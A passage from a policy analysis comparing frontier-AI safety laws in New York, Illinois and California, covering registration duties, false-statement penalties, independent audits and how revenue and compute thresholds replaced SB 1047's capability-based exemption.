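The only remaining prohibition concerns registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the form is the same regardless of how dangerous the model is.

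A large developer can still bind itself to restrict its releases, because California and New York can both fine it for breaking its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing any model above a certain threshold and the developer releases one, it can be liable. Without that promise, neither law stops the release. The developer can also weaken an existing promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This gives companies a reason to promise little. New York tries harder than California to prevent vague frameworks, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

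The amendments made the rule on false statements stricter but reduced the penalty. The bill passed in 2025 covered only knowingly false statements in or about the documents it required, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The amended law prohibits any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, with the same exception as California's for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A sincere but careless assurance can violate the 2026 law, though it would not have violated the 2025 text. New York, like California, can fine only large developers for such statements.

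### Illinois and the outside auditors

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the act's definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of California and New York. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

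The main novelty in the Illinois law is a yearly independent audit. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the audits start on January 1, 2028. Morrison Foerster calls them safety audits of frontier models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them compliance audits, and Wilson Sonsini also says the auditors assess whether companies comply with the act.

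If the audits are compliance audits, an auditor could find that Alder skipped a test it had promised to run, or crossed one of its own thresholds without adding the promised safeguards. But the auditor might have to approve a company that had set its thresholds far too high. A clean audit would show that a company had kept its commitments, not that its model is harmless. Audits under SB 1047 would have had the same limits.

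Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a move away from relying on companies' self-reporting. Self-certification was also a weakness of SB 1047's limited duty exemption. An auditor in Illinois will check a company's account of its safety work, but a favourable finding will not exempt the company from the act the way a favourable test would have under SB 1047.

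California nearly adopted audits first. The July 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. Auditors would have checked whether a developer was following its protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about its safety practices. The committee's staff argued that the public should not rely on large developers to assess themselves. They also acknowledged that few qualified auditors existed, a concern raised about other California AI auditing bills, including Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. They therefore proposed waiting until 2030, whereas Illinois has given the industry about 18 months.

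The staff also cited the RAISE Act's audits as a precedent, but the bill New York's legislature passed did not require audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the audit requirement to earlier drafts.

### The laws compared

The table compares the last version of SB 1047 that included the exemption with the California and New York laws. Illinois differs from those two states mainly in the third row, where it adds annual audits.

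| | SB 1047, June 5, 2024 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as passed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^26 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and over $100 million spent in total | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
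| What lightens the duties | The developer's certificate that the model lacks hazardous capabilities | Revenue of $500 million or less | No formal exemption, but safeguards need only be appropriate | Revenue of $500 million or less |
| Who checks | The developer, with yearly review of certificates by the Frontier Model Division | The developer; the state reviews incident reports | The developer; the state can demand the protocol | The developer; a new state office reviews incident reports |
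| Penalty for a false statement | Perjury, if the signer knew the certificate was false | Up to $1 million, for large developers only | Up to $10 million, then $30 million, if the developer knew | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |

### Reasons that lawmakers gave and patterns in the texts

The legislators who wrote these laws did not describe them as lessons learned from the exemption. The committee that removed the exemption in 2024 handled SB 53 in 2025, and its staff summarised SB 1047 at some length in both analyses without mentioning the exemption. They discussed the version that Newsom vetoed, which no longer had the exemption.

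Their main stated source was the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025 by a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had criticised SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage that the committee's staff quoted in July, the report concluded that computing thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter" to find developers that might deserve closer scrutiny. It also argued that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the number, and that outside assessment was essential because developers could not fully understand the risks on their own.

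The exemption had used the threshold this way, as a simple first filter followed by a closer look at the model. SB 53 also has a second filter, but it is based on the company's revenue. The July analysis explains that the revenue line was meant to spare smaller start-ups, and the Legislature's findings also mention not burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim is reasonable, but revenue measures what a company can afford rather than what its model can do, and Elm is both small and at the frontier. The Legislature acknowledged part of this problem, warning in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

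Other lawmakers gave reasons that had even less to do with exempting harmless models. Hochul wanted more specific obligations. Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in Illinois, wanted safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurred, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

In the later laws, lawmakers chose dividing lines that a company can apply without judging what its model might do, though nobody cited this as a lesson from SB 1047. A company knows last year's revenue exactly and can estimate beforehand how much computing power training will take. Neither figure requires the kind of forecast that the industry coalition called impossible in 2024.

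The duties also became lighter for everyone, which makes an exemption for harmless models less valuable. Under SB 1047 without the exemption, Birch would have owed the full safety duties. Under SB 53, it fills in a short report if its revenue is below the law's threshold.

But lighter duties also prevent less harm. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, the full duties were worth imposing if more than 6 percent of exemptions were mistaken. Duties that cost a tenth as much and are a tenth as likely to work would cost $300,000 and save an average of $5 million per mistaken exemption, so the break-even point would still be 6 percent. Lighter duties make it cheaper to treat a harmless model as dangerous, but they don't help a state tell which models are harmless.

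California could still return to a capability test. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether the Legislature should change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The committee's September analysis expressly allows for criteria based on what models can do. But the department must favour definitions that companies can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. SB 1047's exemption would have done poorly on all three because a developer at the frontier could not have known before training whether it would qualify, the test depended on circular definitions, and the developer judged its own results. Published benchmarks and outside testers could make a new capability test easier to verify, though probably less simple. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027.
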